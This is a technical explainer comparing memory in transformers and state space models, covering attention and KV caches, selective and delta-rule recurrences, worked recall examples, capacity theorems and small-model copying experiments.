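# Memory in transformers and state space models: attention over stored tokens and compressed recurrent state

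## How attention and recurrent state each hold the past

Transformers and state space models (SSMs) are two families of neural network for processing sequences, and both can serve as the core of a large language model. A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To do this well, it needs some record of what came before, since a name on the first page may determine a word on the tenth. A transformer stores a separate entry for every earlier piece of text and goes through the entries again each time a new piece arrives. An SSM updates one fixed-size array of numbers at each step, so whatever it keeps of the text must fit in that array.

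*On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, a Goomba Lab essay by one of the designers of Mamba, the best-known SSM, likens the transformer to a database and the SSM to a brain, an analogy the author admits is a bit superficial. More usefully, the essay recommends comparing the two designs by what they carry from one step to the next, and focusing less on the computations they are known for. What a model carries forward is also the right place to start for anyone who wants to find, read or change something it remembers.

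### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand of them) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector at a position. It computes something and adds it on, and the running sum at each position goes by the name of the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write one transformer layer as

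$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

leaving out a normalisation step. Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that arrives from the layer below, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its share. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position by itself. Only attention carries anything from one position to another.

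An SSM keeps the additive residual stream but uses a recurrent layer instead of attention to carry information between tokens, so the comparison here is between those two components. Many recurrent layers also contain a short convolution, a small filter that mixes each token with only the few before it.

### Attention: one entry per token

An attention layer multiplies the residual vector at position $t$ by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. Roughly, the key describes what a token has to offer, the query describes what a token is looking for, and the value is the content that gets passed along. The output at position $t$ is a weighted average of the values so far:

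$$o_t = \sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

The dot product $q_t\cdot k_i$ is large when the query and key point the same way. Here $d$ is the number of entries in the key vector. The exponential followed by the division is the softmax. It makes every weight positive, makes the weights add up to one, and exaggerates differences, so one good match can take nearly all of the weight. A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

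Later tokens do not change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the model computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) attributes both the strength and the inefficiency of attention to the fact that it does not compress its context at all. Nothing is lost, but the cache grows with every token, and the model must read the whole cache for each new one.

The cache stores each token's entry in its own slot, so in a given layer the entry for token 57 is in slot 57 and can be found without a search. The contents of the entries are less separate, because by the twentieth layer the residual stream at position 57 has already taken in information from earlier positions. The key and value there therefore describe token 57 in its context, and sometimes mostly the context.

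### A recurrence, and what "selective" adds

The SSM works by a recurrence, a rule that computes the new state from the old one and the current input:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t$$

In Mamba, $x_t$ is a single number, one channel of the layer's input, and the recurrent state $s_t$ is a vector of $N$ numbers that starts at zero. $A_t$ determines how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ how the input enters the state, and $C_t$ how the layer reads the state out. The layer runs one such recurrence for each of its $D$ channels, so its full state has $DN$ numbers. According to Goomba Lab, one difference between these models and older recurrent networks is that their state is several times larger than the input.

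Earlier SSMs used the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every step. This makes training fast because the whole recurrence can be computed as a convolution with a fixed kernel, but the layer then treats every token alike. Gu and Dao illustrate this limitation with selective copying, a task in which a model must reproduce marked tokens separated by random amounts of filler. A fixed rule can count steps, but it cannot store the marked tokens in the state while keeping the filler out.

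Their remedy was to compute some of the parameters from the current token, and this is what "selective" means. In Mamba the token determines $B_t$, $C_t$ and a step size $\Delta_t$. The matrix $A$ remains a fixed, learned parameter, but it enters the recurrence only through the formula $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, so the decay varies from token to token all the same. (The Gradient's *Mamba Explained*, a widely useful introduction, has $A$ itself depend on the input, which does not match the algorithm in the original paper.)

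The step size acts as a gate. Take a state of a single number with $A=-1$ and $B=1$. Gu and Dao's discretisation formula then gives

$$s_t = e^{-\Delta_t}s_{t-1} + (1-e^{-\Delta_t})\,x_t$$

With $\Delta_t = 0.1$, the state keeps about 90% of its old content and takes in 10% of the new token, while with $\Delta_t = 3$ it keeps 5% and takes in 95%. A model that learns to produce small steps for filler and large ones for marked tokens can do selective copying, as long as the state has enough capacity. Varying the step size from token to token rules out the convolution, so Gu and Dao had to write a parallel algorithm to make training practical.

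A transformer computes which stored tokens are relevant when a query arrives. A selective SSM updates its state as each token arrives, so how much of that token it keeps is determined before later queries are known.

### A state in the shape of a matrix

Many current recurrent layers descend from attention. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential in the softmax with a plain dot product of transformed queries and keys. Leave out the normalisation and the transformation, and the output becomes

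$$o_t = \sum_{i\le t} v_i\,(k_i\cdot q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i\le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\,q_t$$

The bracket on the right does not contain the query. A model can therefore add it up as it goes along and throw the individual keys and values away:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Linear attention holds the past in a state $S_t$, a matrix with one row for each component of the value and one column for each component of the key. A transformer with softmax attention cannot use such a matrix and has to keep its keys, because $\exp(q\cdot k)$ does not split exactly into one factor for the query and another, of finite size, for the key.

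This is an SSM in different notation. Each row of $S_t$ is a state vector $s_t$, the key corresponds to $B_t$, the query to $C_t$, and the component of the value to $x_t$. $A_t$ is the identity, so nothing in the state decays. Multiplying $S_{t-1}$ by a decay factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, computed from the token, gives Mamba-2, the successor of Mamba. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026), a paper on models that process video, writes its state in SSM notation, with the step size setting how strongly each position writes to the state.

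Purely additive writing has an obvious defect. When the same key comes up twice with different values, the state holds the sum of both. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, proposed a correction borrowed from a much older learning rule, the delta rule. Before writing, the layer reads what the state currently returns for the new key, and it writes only the difference:

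$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The write strength $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\beta_t = 0$, the state doesn't change. If $\beta_t = 1$ and the key has length one, the updated state returns exactly $v_t$ for that key. The matrix $S$ can also be seen as the weights of a tiny network that learns to map keys to values as the model reads the prompt, with one training step per token. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) describes the key as the input, the value as the target and $\beta_t$ as the learning rate.

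The delta rule edits one association at a time, and so it is slow to clear out a state when the text changes subject. Decay has the opposite weakness: it can empty the state quickly, but it fades every association by the same factor, including those the model still needs. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, put the two together in the gated delta rule,

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

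where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\alpha_t$ near 1 this is the delta rule again, and with $\alpha_t$ near 0 it wipes the state and starts afresh. The layer built on it is Gated DeltaNet.

Newer variants include Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which gives each key component its own decay rate, and Gated DeltaNet-2, which uses separate gates for erasing and writing where earlier versions used $\beta_t$ for both. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) distinguishes Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, which add new material to a fading state, from the DeltaNet family, which first subtracts what the state already returns. The paper also writes the matrix transposed, which can confuse readers who move between the papers.

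### Three keys in a state with room for two

To illustrate these rules, suppose each key has two components and each value is a single number, so the whole state is a pair of numbers. Three tokens arrive in turn, with keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ and values 2, 5 and 7. All three keys have length one. The first two are perpendicular, and the third has dot products of 0.6 and 0.8 with them.

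Under additive writing the state ends up as

$$2\,(1,0) + 5\,(0,1) + 7\,(0.6,0.8) = (6.2,\ 10.6)$$

A query equal to the first key returns the first number, 6.2, but the stored value was 2. The extra 4.2 comes from the third value, because its key overlaps with the first key.

With the delta rule at full strength, the first two writes give the state $(2,5)$, and both values can still be read exactly. When the third token arrives, the layer reads the state with the new key and gets $0.6\times 2 + 0.8\times 5 = 5.2$. The target is 7, so the layer writes the missing 1.8 along the third key, which adds $(1.08, 1.44)$ and makes the state $(3.08, 6.44)$. Reading with the third key now returns exactly 7, but reading with the first returns 3.08 instead of 2. The error is smaller than before, and it falls entirely on the older entries.

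Softmax attention stores the three keys and values unchanged. Suppose it multiplies its dot products by 10 before taking exponentials. This factor represents a trained model's ability to make its query and key vectors as long as it needs. A query for the first key then produces scores of 10, 0 and 6. The first value receives about 98.2% of the weight and the third about 1.8%, so the result is roughly 2.09.

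| Rule | What the layer holds after three tokens | Key 1 (value 2) | Key 2 (value 5) | Key 3 (value 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | (6.2, 10.6) | 6.2 | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Additive, decay of 0.5 per step | (4.7, 8.1) | 4.7 | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| Delta rule, full strength | (3.08, 6.44) | 3.08 | 6.44 | 7 |
| Softmax, scores × 10 | three keys, three values | 2.09 | 5.24 | 6.69 |

Decay brings the first reading closer to the correct value, but only 0.5 of the 4.7 still comes from the first value.

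Softmax is not exact either, and its error on the third key is larger than the delta rule's. But that error arises during reading, and scaling up the query vector can make it as small as desired because the stored entries are still intact. The recurrent state's errors arise during writing, and no query can undo them without knowledge of the other entries. These errors were unavoidable here because the keys lie in a plane, which has only two perpendicular directions. Yang and colleagues note that, in general, the number of mutually perpendicular keys cannot exceed the key dimension.

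### Weights over past tokens that the layer never stores

The recurrence never compares the current token with an earlier one. Yet its output does depend on the earlier ones, and one can work out by how much. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, did this for Mamba. Starting from an empty state, the first two steps are

$$s_1 = B_1x_1, \qquad s_2 = A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2$$

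and so the second output is $y_2 = C_2A_2B_1x_1 + C_2B_2x_2$. Carry on in this way and the output at step $t$ is a weighted sum over all inputs so far, in which input $j$ has the weight

$$\tilde a_{t,j} = C_t\,\big(A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{j+1}\big)\,B_j$$

These weights, usually called implicit attention, form a table with a row for each output and a column for each input, as attention weights do. $C_t$ acts as the query and $B_j$ as the key. The product between them, which has no counterpart in softmax attention, represents the combined effect on the state of every token between $j$ and $t$.

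The weights are not normalised and, unlike softmax weights, can be negative. In the example, with the first key as the query, additive writing gives the three values the weights 1, 0 and 0.6. The delta rule gives them 0.64, −0.48 and 0.6, which yields $1.28 - 2.4 + 4.2 = 3.08$. The second weight is negative because the third write removed everything stored along the third key, including part of the second entry, and what remains of that entry has a negative component along the first key.

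A transformer has one of these tables per attention head, whereas Mamba has one per channel, each a sum of $N$ simpler tables. Of the two small image models that Ali and colleagues compare, the Mamba model has 384 channels and the transformer has 3 heads. They also use the tables as maps of which inputs an output relies on, and report scores comparable to those of the same technique on transformers. Their tables cover only the recurrence and leave out the gating and short convolution around it. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) includes both in the calculation and extends it to other recurrent layers, including Griffin and RWKV.

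Unlike a transformer, an SSM does not store its past tokens, even in a disguised form. After the third token in the example, the delta-rule layer holds only the numbers 3.08 and 6.44. A text of just two tokens, with keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and values 3.08 and 6.44, would have left exactly the same state, and every later output of the layer would be the same too. The weights in the table describe how the state was produced, but they cannot be recovered from the state. To compute them, a researcher needs the parameters of every past step, and has to get these by running the text again or by having logged them the first time.

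Later tokens in an SSM also have less control over which earlier tokens they read. In a transformer, token 500 can give token 3 a large weight even if every token in between gave it little or no weight. In an SSM, token 500 has its own $C_t$, but token 3's contribution to the state has already been multiplied by every $A$ since then. If the product of those $A$'s is close to zero, no choice of $C_t$ can recover that contribution.

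The difference matters when a server reuses its work on one prompt for the next. *Tandem* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes two prompts that share their first 350 tokens and then diverge. After processing the first prompt, a server can cut its KV cache back to 350 entries and continue with the second. It can't cut back the recurrent state, which has also absorbed the later tokens, so it needs a copy that it saved earlier. If the latest usable copy dates from token 300, the server has to process 50 tokens again. In the paper's recordings of a phone assistant at work, the standard software reprocessed 111 shared tokens per request for this reason, which took about 140 milliseconds each time.

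### The two memories in a real model

The model in that study, Qwen3.5-4B, is a hybrid with both kinds of memory. Every fourth one of its 32 layers is a full attention layer, and the other 24 are Gated DeltaNet layers. Chen and colleagues report that the recurrent state of the 24 Gated DeltaNet layers takes up 50.25 MiB regardless of the text's length, while the 8 attention layers add 32 KiB of KV cache for every token.

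The two memories are equal in size at about 1,600 tokens, or a few pages of text. Below that length, the compressed state is larger than the KV cache. The phone assistant's text prompts averaged 648 tokens, for which the cache needs only about 20 MiB. At 100,000 tokens, the cache takes about 3 GiB, some sixty times the size of the state, even though only a quarter of the layers contribute to it. Bytes are a crude measure of what a memory holds, but these figures show that the state in a modern recurrent layer is larger than the small summary vectors of older recurrent networks.

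Designs like this have become common. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, list eleven of the strongest open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) as of 22 September 2026. Five of them contain recurrent layers: three Qwen3.8 models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. In each of the five, recurrent layers outnumber the others by roughly three to one. All eleven models retain a way to look up individual tokens, which suggests that developers do not trust a recurrent state alone. Tan and colleagues caution that such a list cannot show that any one mechanism makes a model better, because the models also differ in training and scale.

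Interpretability research has not kept pace with this. Barez and colleagues observe that most of the methods in their survey were developed on transformers, and that several were designed around the residual stream, the MLPs and attention. Researchers have adapted some of these methods to Mamba and RWKV, with varying success. The survey's open questions for recurrent models include how the state stores and updates information, and how to trace a cause through a long series of updates. In Kimi K3, tools that examine only attention cover about a quarter of the layers that move information between tokens.

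### Retrieving from the prompt and recalling from training

So far, "memory" has meant what the model carries along from the current text, but a language model also remembers facts from training. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Nadia's locker is number 4417" and, a page later, a question asking for the number. Answering it requires in-context retrieval. The number appears only in the prompt, so the model has to carry it forward in the KV cache or the recurrent state. Answering a question about the capital of Mongolia, when the prompt doesn't contain the answer, requires factual recall. The model learned the answer in training and stores it in its weights, which are the same for every prompt.

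The difference between attention and recurrence directly affects how a model recalls earlier parts of its input. The gap between the two kinds of model should be smaller for facts learned in training, because both can store those in ordinary weights. The evidence does differ between these two types of recall.

Recalling a fact stored in the weights can still depend on memory of the context. To name the capital of Mongolia, the model has to combine the words "Mongolia" and "capital", which are at different positions. Barez and colleagues summarise that in transformers, attention usually routes information between positions, while MLPs often retrieve the facts. In an SSM, that information has to pass through the state. A model might therefore have the fact in its weights and still fail because its state did not retain the name.

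### Two ways of intervening

Researchers change something inside a model and watch the output to learn which part of the model an answer depends on. Much of the evidence on both architectures comes from two such methods.

In activation patching, also known as interchange intervention, a researcher runs a model on two inputs with different answers, inserts an internal activation from one run at the same place in the other, and lets the computation continue. If the answer switches, that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two inputs. If nothing happens, either the information was elsewhere or the model had a second copy of it. The Gradient demonstrates the method on Mamba with a sentence in which one of two people, Shelby and Emma, gives the other an apple, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. Patching the hidden state shows information about the giver's name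 moving from where the name occurs to the end of the sentence. The state is the natural thing to patch in a recurrent layer, but patching it is imprecise because it replaces everything the layer holds of the text so far.

Knockout blocks the flow of information from one token position to another to test whether the answer depends on it. In a transformer, the researcher sets the attention weight between the two positions to zero in the layers of interest. A recurrent layer computes no such weight, so the researcher can instead prevent the earlier token from writing to the state, which hides it from all later positions and not only the one under study. Another option is to unroll the recurrence into a sum over earlier tokens and leave out that token's term. Under the delta rule, these two methods can give quite different results, because a token that writes to the state also erases part of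 what was there.

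## What can be proved about a memory of fixed size

Two different texts can leave a model in the same recurrent state, as the example with three keys showed, and the model then continues identically after both. Most impossibility proofs for these models use this fact, comparing the number of texts a model has to distinguish with the number of states it has.

### Counting states

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, apply the argument to copying. The model reads a random string of $n$ tokens over an alphabet of $D$ symbols, then a marker, and must repeat the string without a mistake. After the marker it receives nothing new. It computes the first output token from the state, updates the state with that token, computes the second, and so on, so the state at the marker determines the whole output. A state of $b$ bits has at most $2^b$ possible values, which means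 the model has at most $2^b$ possible answers. There are $D^n$ equally likely strings, and each answer is correct for only one of them. Hence

$$P(\text{perfect copy}) \le \frac{2^b}{D^n}$$

With 32 symbols, each token carries five bits, so a 1,000-bit state can hold at most 200 tokens. The chance of success is at most 1 in 32 for 201 tokens and about 1 in $10^{15}$ for 210.

Jelassi and colleagues allow any update rule, any number of parameters and any amount of computation, so the bound covers Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and any stack of such layers, as long as $b$ counts the bits of all the layers together. The derivation does assume that the strings are random. Ordinary prose is partly predictable, so a model that predicts it well needs fewer bits to record each token. At two bits per token, the same 1,000 bits would hold about 500 tokens.

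### Copying with two layers of attention

The same paper constructs a small transformer that copies much longer strings. At each step, the transformer finds the last few tokens of its output in the original string and outputs the token that follows them there.

The first layer gathers the last $m$ tokens at each position into one vector. Attention heads compute averages, so the layer recovers individual tokens by subtracting scaled averages. For example, if one head averages the last three tokens and another averages the last two, three times the first average minus twice the second is the token two places back. With enough such heads, each limited to a fixed number of recent tokens, the layer recovers all $m$ tokens. Every position in the original then has the $m$ tokens before it as its key and the token itself as its value.

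As the model writes the copy, a single head in the second layer uses the last $m$ tokens written as its query and compares it with all the keys. The correct position gets the highest score by a fixed margin, so a large enough scaling factor before the softmax gives it nearly all the weight. The head returns the token stored there, the model writes it, and the process repeats. The first $m$ tokens of the copy have fewer than $m$ copied tokens before them, so the construction locates them by counting from the markers at the start of the text and the start of the copy.

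The method works when no run of $m$ tokens occurs twice in the original string. For random strings of $n$ tokens drawn from $D$ symbols, the probability of a repeat is below $n^2/D^m$. With 32 symbols and 1,000 tokens, runs of six keep this probability under 0.1%. Each additional token in the run allows a string about 5.7 times as long at the same error, so the size of the network only has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length.

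This method can fail when the original repeats a run of tokens. Suppose $m = 3$, each token is a letter, and the original contains both "then" and "them". After the model has written "the", two keys match equally well, so the head gives each half the weight and returns a blend of "n" and "m". Matching longer runs solves this case, but a song's refrain or a standard clause in a contract can be longer than any run the network was built for. Jelassi and colleagues found the same weakness in a transformer that had learned to copy from examples. Its accuracy fell when the repeated run reached five tokens.

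The counting bound also applies to this transformer. Its parameters barely grow with the string's length, but its KV cache grows with every token, and Jelassi and colleagues note that the total memory is close to the minimum that copying requires.

### Recall needs the whole table

People seldom need a model to repeat an entire prompt. In associative recall the answer is a single token, so counting possible outputs doesn't prove that the state must be large. The state must still be large because the query comes last, so the model has to store enough to answer any possible query.

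Suppose a prompt assigns one of $V$ possible values to each of $N$ fixed keys. There are $V^N$ possible assignments, so if the state has fewer than $N\log_2 V$ bits, two different assignments must produce the same state. They differ on at least one key. If the model is then queried for that key, it gives the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in at least one of them. With 1,000 keys and 1,024 possible values, the state needs at least 10,000 bits, although each answer contains only ten.

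Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, prove that any recurrent model that solves a version of the task with several queries on inputs of length $N$ needs $\Omega(N)$ bits of state, which means at least some constant times $N$. The theorem requires the entries of the state to be bounded.

*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) covers a wider set of tasks: returning the token at a given position, the token that follows a given token, or the token that follows a given run of tokens, and deciding whether a token occurs more than a given number of times. Each task has a constant-size transformer that solves it, though the precision of the transformer's numbers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. A recurrent model whose memory grows more slowly than the input fails at all four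 tasks once the input is long enough.

In their proof, Alice runs the model on the text and hands the final state to Bob, who continues running the model from that state on the query. Bob can copy the state and try a different query on each copy. If the model always answers correctly, he can ask for every position and reconstruct the text, so the state must have contained all of it. Wen and colleagues stress that recurrent models can still retrieve from a context, but by the theorem, the length of context they can retrieve from grows at most in proportion to the size of the state.

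### What a chain of thought adds

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token they write adds another pass through the network. This gives a recurrent model more computation, so it can work through a long calculation with a small state. Wen and colleagues prove that a chain of thought lets constant-size recurrent models solve some problems they cannot solve directly. The proof relies on an assumption from complexity theory that is widely believed but unproven.

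A chain of thought cannot recover information that the state has lost. The model computes every word of the chain from the state, so Bob can write the whole chain himself, but he learns nothing more about Alice's text by doing so. The model therefore still cannot solve any of the four retrieval tasks, however long the chain.

Some tasks depend on retrieval without appearing to. One example is deciding whether a network of points and links is a tree, which means it is connected and has no loops. Suppose a network has two hubs, and each remaining point is linked to one of them at random. The last line of the prompt adds a link between two points that are next to each other on the list. If they belong to different hubs, the new link joins the two groups into a tree. If they share a hub, it closes a loop and the groups stay separate. Because the final link could join any neighbouring pair, the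 model needs memory in proportion to the number of points, even though the answer is only yes or no. A transformer can solve the problem by writing out a walk through the network.

Wen and colleagues also show that adding either a search tool that accepts regular expressions (patterns that can specify positions as well as words) or a single attention layer on top of the recurrent ones is enough to repair the recurrent model. A tool that only reports which token follows a given token is not enough. If every second token in a text is a comma, the tool returns a comma for any word the model looks up, which doesn't help it find the word at position 57. With the added attention layer, a constant-size model can solve all four retrieval tasks without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, it can carry out any computation that takes polynomial time. The added layer has a KV cache, so the model's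 total memory grows with the text again, although only in one layer. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but Wen and colleagues leave open whether training would find them.

Conversely, a transformer with a chain of thought can simulate any constant-size recurrent model, though it needs extra steps. Conference slides by Wen and colleagues list tasks that some recurrent networks can solve but transformers without a chain of thought cannot, including simulating certain finite-state machines.

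### Fifty mebibytes is a lot of bits

The recurrent state of Qwen3.5-4B, the hybrid described earlier, occupies 50.25 MiB, or about $4.2\times10^8$ bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so by the counting bound a state of that size could hold about 27 million such tokens.

So counting bits cannot explain why a recurrent model would fail after a few thousand tokens. Jelassi and colleagues make the same point with a smaller example, calculating that 1,000 32-bit numbers have room for at least 2,000 tokens. They also report that large pretrained Mamba models failed to copy texts for which their states had enough bits.

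The bound is loose because it assumes a model can use its bits in any way, for instance by numbering every possible text and storing the number. A real recurrent layer adds vectors to its state and reads them out with dot products. It also rounds its numbers at each step, which gradually corrupts anything stored in the last digits. A more realistic limit has to account for the form of the state.

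### One key per dimension

Take one head of linear attention with state $S$ and keys of $d_k$ components. After purely additive writing, reading with key $j$ gives

$$S k_j = v_j\,(k_j\cdot k_j) + \sum_{i\neq j} v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_j)$$

If the keys have length one, the first term is the value to be retrieved and the sum is interference. The interference is zero for every choice of values only if the keys are mutually perpendicular, and a space of $d_k$ dimensions has at most $d_k$ mutually perpendicular directions. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) gives the same limit for a square state and notes that retrieval gets worse gradually beyond it, because the layer never drops a whole entry.

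A better writing rule can remove the requirement that the keys be perpendicular, but it cannot raise the limit of $d_k$ pairs. Even if $S$ is chosen with all the pairs known in advance, it must satisfy $S k_i = v_i$ for every pair. Such an $S$ exists whenever the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A space of $d_k$ dimensions contains at most $d_k$ independent vectors, so once that many independent keys are stored, any further key is a weighted sum $\sum_i c_i k_i$ of them. Reading with that key must return $\sum_i c_i v_i$, whatever value the layer was supposed to store.

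In the earlier example, any state that returns exactly 2 and 5 for the first two keys must return 5.2 for the third, although the correct value is 7. Gates and the delta rule can change which of the three readings is wrong, but they cannot make all three correct.

*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) expresses the capacity as $d_k$ value vectors or, equivalently, as $d_k d_v$ single numbers, where $d_v$ is the length of a value vector. For a head with $d_k = d_v = 128$ and 16-bit entries, the counting bound would allow about 16,800 random tokens from the vocabulary of 50,000, but the head can store arbitrary values exactly for at most 128 keys.

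### From exact storage to the right token

A language model only has to pick the right token from a finite vocabulary, so it doesn't need to store values exactly. A noisy value is good enough if it is still closer to the right token than to any other. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) finds that the capacity of a matrix memory depends heavily on whether retrieval must be exact or the correct target only has to receive the highest score. Even under the looser criterion, a $d\times d$ matrix fails once the number of associations grows in proportion to $d^2$.

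Trained models fall between the two limits. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), the number of pairs that small linear attention models recalled grew roughly in proportion to the size of the state, at about one pair for every 32 numbers with a vocabulary of 8,192. At that rate, a state of 4,096 numbers would hold about 128 pairs. If that state were a single square matrix, it would have 64 key dimensions, and the model would recall twice as many pairs as it could store exactly. Accuracy fell smoothly as the number of pairs rose. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) likewise finds that gated linear attention needs a larger state to recall more pairs, while softmax attention stays close to perfect.

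Storing one pair per 32 numbers uses only a small share of the available bits. Two tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192 carry at most 26 bits, while 32 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 512. Even at this rate, the state of Qwen3.5-4B would hold several hundred thousand pairs, though this estimate is probably far too high. The experiments used models of at most 4.4 million parameters trained only on recall, whereas a language model also needs its state for much else. In addition, a query in one layer can read only that layer's state, and a pair is effectively lost if no later query resembles its key.

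There is also evidence that models leave part of their state unused. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) points to recent findings that the states of pretrained linear attention models have a low effective rank, meaning that most of their content lies along a few directions. The keys and values limit this rank, so if a model's keys are all much alike, a larger matrix will not separate them. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for a related kind of memory, errors that shrink as the memory grows from errors that come from the geometry of the stored vectors. The key dimension thus sets an upper limit for each head, and how close a model gets to that limit depends on what it has learned to write to its state.

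### Bounds without a limit on precision

Bounds in bits don't limit how few numbers a memory can use, because a single number of unlimited precision could encode a whole library in its digits. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) closes this loophole for a particular class of models. In the paper's task, inputs arrive in shuffled order, each labelled with one of $R$ keys. To predict the next number, the model has to find the most recent input with the current key, estimate a set of unknown coefficients from noisy data, and apply them to that input.

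The theorem covers SSMs whose first layer is selective and whose later layers have fixed transitions. Their state needs at least on the order of $R/\log R$ dimensions in total across heads and layers. With fewer dimensions, the model's excess error accumulates at a steady rate however long the text is. A construction with about $2R$ dimensions per head succeeds, so the bound is nearly tight. Softmax attention can do the task with vectors whose length grows only with $\log R$, but it must also keep past tokens in its cache.

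Arda and colleagues need no limit on precision because they restrict how the layers compute. Their class includes gates and the delta rule, but no layer that could pack many values into the digits of one number. The counting bound holds for any update, but only if the memory has a finite number of bits.

Storing the tokens is not enough either. With a fixed number of layers, linear attention fails this task at any width, even when it can access the whole history. It can estimate the coefficients from roughly matched inputs, because the errors average out, but it cannot select the one input it needs. Selecting that input requires a sharp nonlinear step, which comes from the softmax in attention and from the sigmoid gates in a selective SSM.

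### What a fixed state can do

The nonlinear step can also come from the feed-forward networks between the layers, which the models in that theorem lack. Nishikawa and Suzuki (2024), in *State Space Models Are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection*, study SSMs with fixed filters, which on their own treat every token alike. They prove that such a layer, placed between two feed-forward networks, can return the value whose key best matches the query, to any desired accuracy. The best key must match better than the others by some margin, and a smaller margin requires larger networks. With two SSM layers, the number of parameters needed for copying grows only with a power of the logarithm of the text's length.

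This theorem and the counting bound can both hold, despite the apparent contradiction, if the model keeps its past inputs or stores its state with ever greater precision. Nishikawa and Suzuki present their result as a way to avoid memory that grows with the text, but they count parameters and set no limit on the bits in the activations, and their filters span the entire sequence. They also describe the earlier result, by Jelassi and colleagues, as one about a single SSM layer, but that bound applies to any stack of layers with any networks in between.

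Their proof establishes that choosing tokens according to the input doesn't require attention. It does not cover Mamba, linear attention or training. Experiments by Arda and colleagues give a reason for caution, because a transformer without softmax did badly at finding inputs by key even though it still had its feed-forward layers.

For some tasks, a fixed state needs less memory than attention. Arda and colleagues show that if the relevant input always lies a fixed, short distance back, a short convolution can fetch it while a small state accumulates the estimate. To reach the same rate of error, attention with a fixed number of layers needs a context that grows with the square root of the text's length.

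The order of the prompt can matter even more. Suppose the task is to find a run of five tokens in a long string over 32 symbols and return the token after it. If the string comes first, the model has to remember enough to answer for any run, and the memory it needs grows with the string. If the run comes first, the state can hold it in 25 bits, use another 25 for the last five tokens read, and compare the two at each step. When they match, the model stores the next token in five more bits and ignores the rest of the string. A few dozen bits are enough for a string of any length. Jelassi and colleagues found that the recurrent models they trained on this version kept working on strings longer than any in training.

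## Small models trained on recall and copying tasks

The theorems do not establish what models learn in practice, so researchers train small ones from scratch on copying and recall tasks. They use random text so that the models cannot rely on facts or stock phrases.

### Copying strings of letters

After their proof about copying, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to repeat random strings of letters. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. It had 40 million parameters, the largest size they could get to work. They counted a copy as correct only if every letter matched.

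On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers learned the task from about a hundredth of the training examples that Mamba needed. The LSTM did not learn it at all.

A second experiment tested whether the models had learned a general method. Jelassi and colleagues trained each model on strings of at most 50 letters until it copied them perfectly, then tested it on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. The transformers declined more slowly, at a rate that depended on their positional encoding, the way a transformer represents token order. RoPE, the usual choice, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. RoPE did much worse than ALiBi, which lowers the scores of distant tokens, and worse than no encoding at all. The best transformer used Hard-ALiBi, which restricts some heads to a fixed number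 of recent tokens, and copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

Hard-ALiBi comes from the copying transformer that Jelassi and colleagues constructed for their proof, which gave this model an advantage that Mamba lacked. Still, Mamba's sharp drop in accuracy can't be explained by a lack of room in its state, because a string of 60 random letters carries about 282 bits, which would fit in nine 32-bit numbers. Mamba had learned a way of copying that worked only at the lengths it was trained on.

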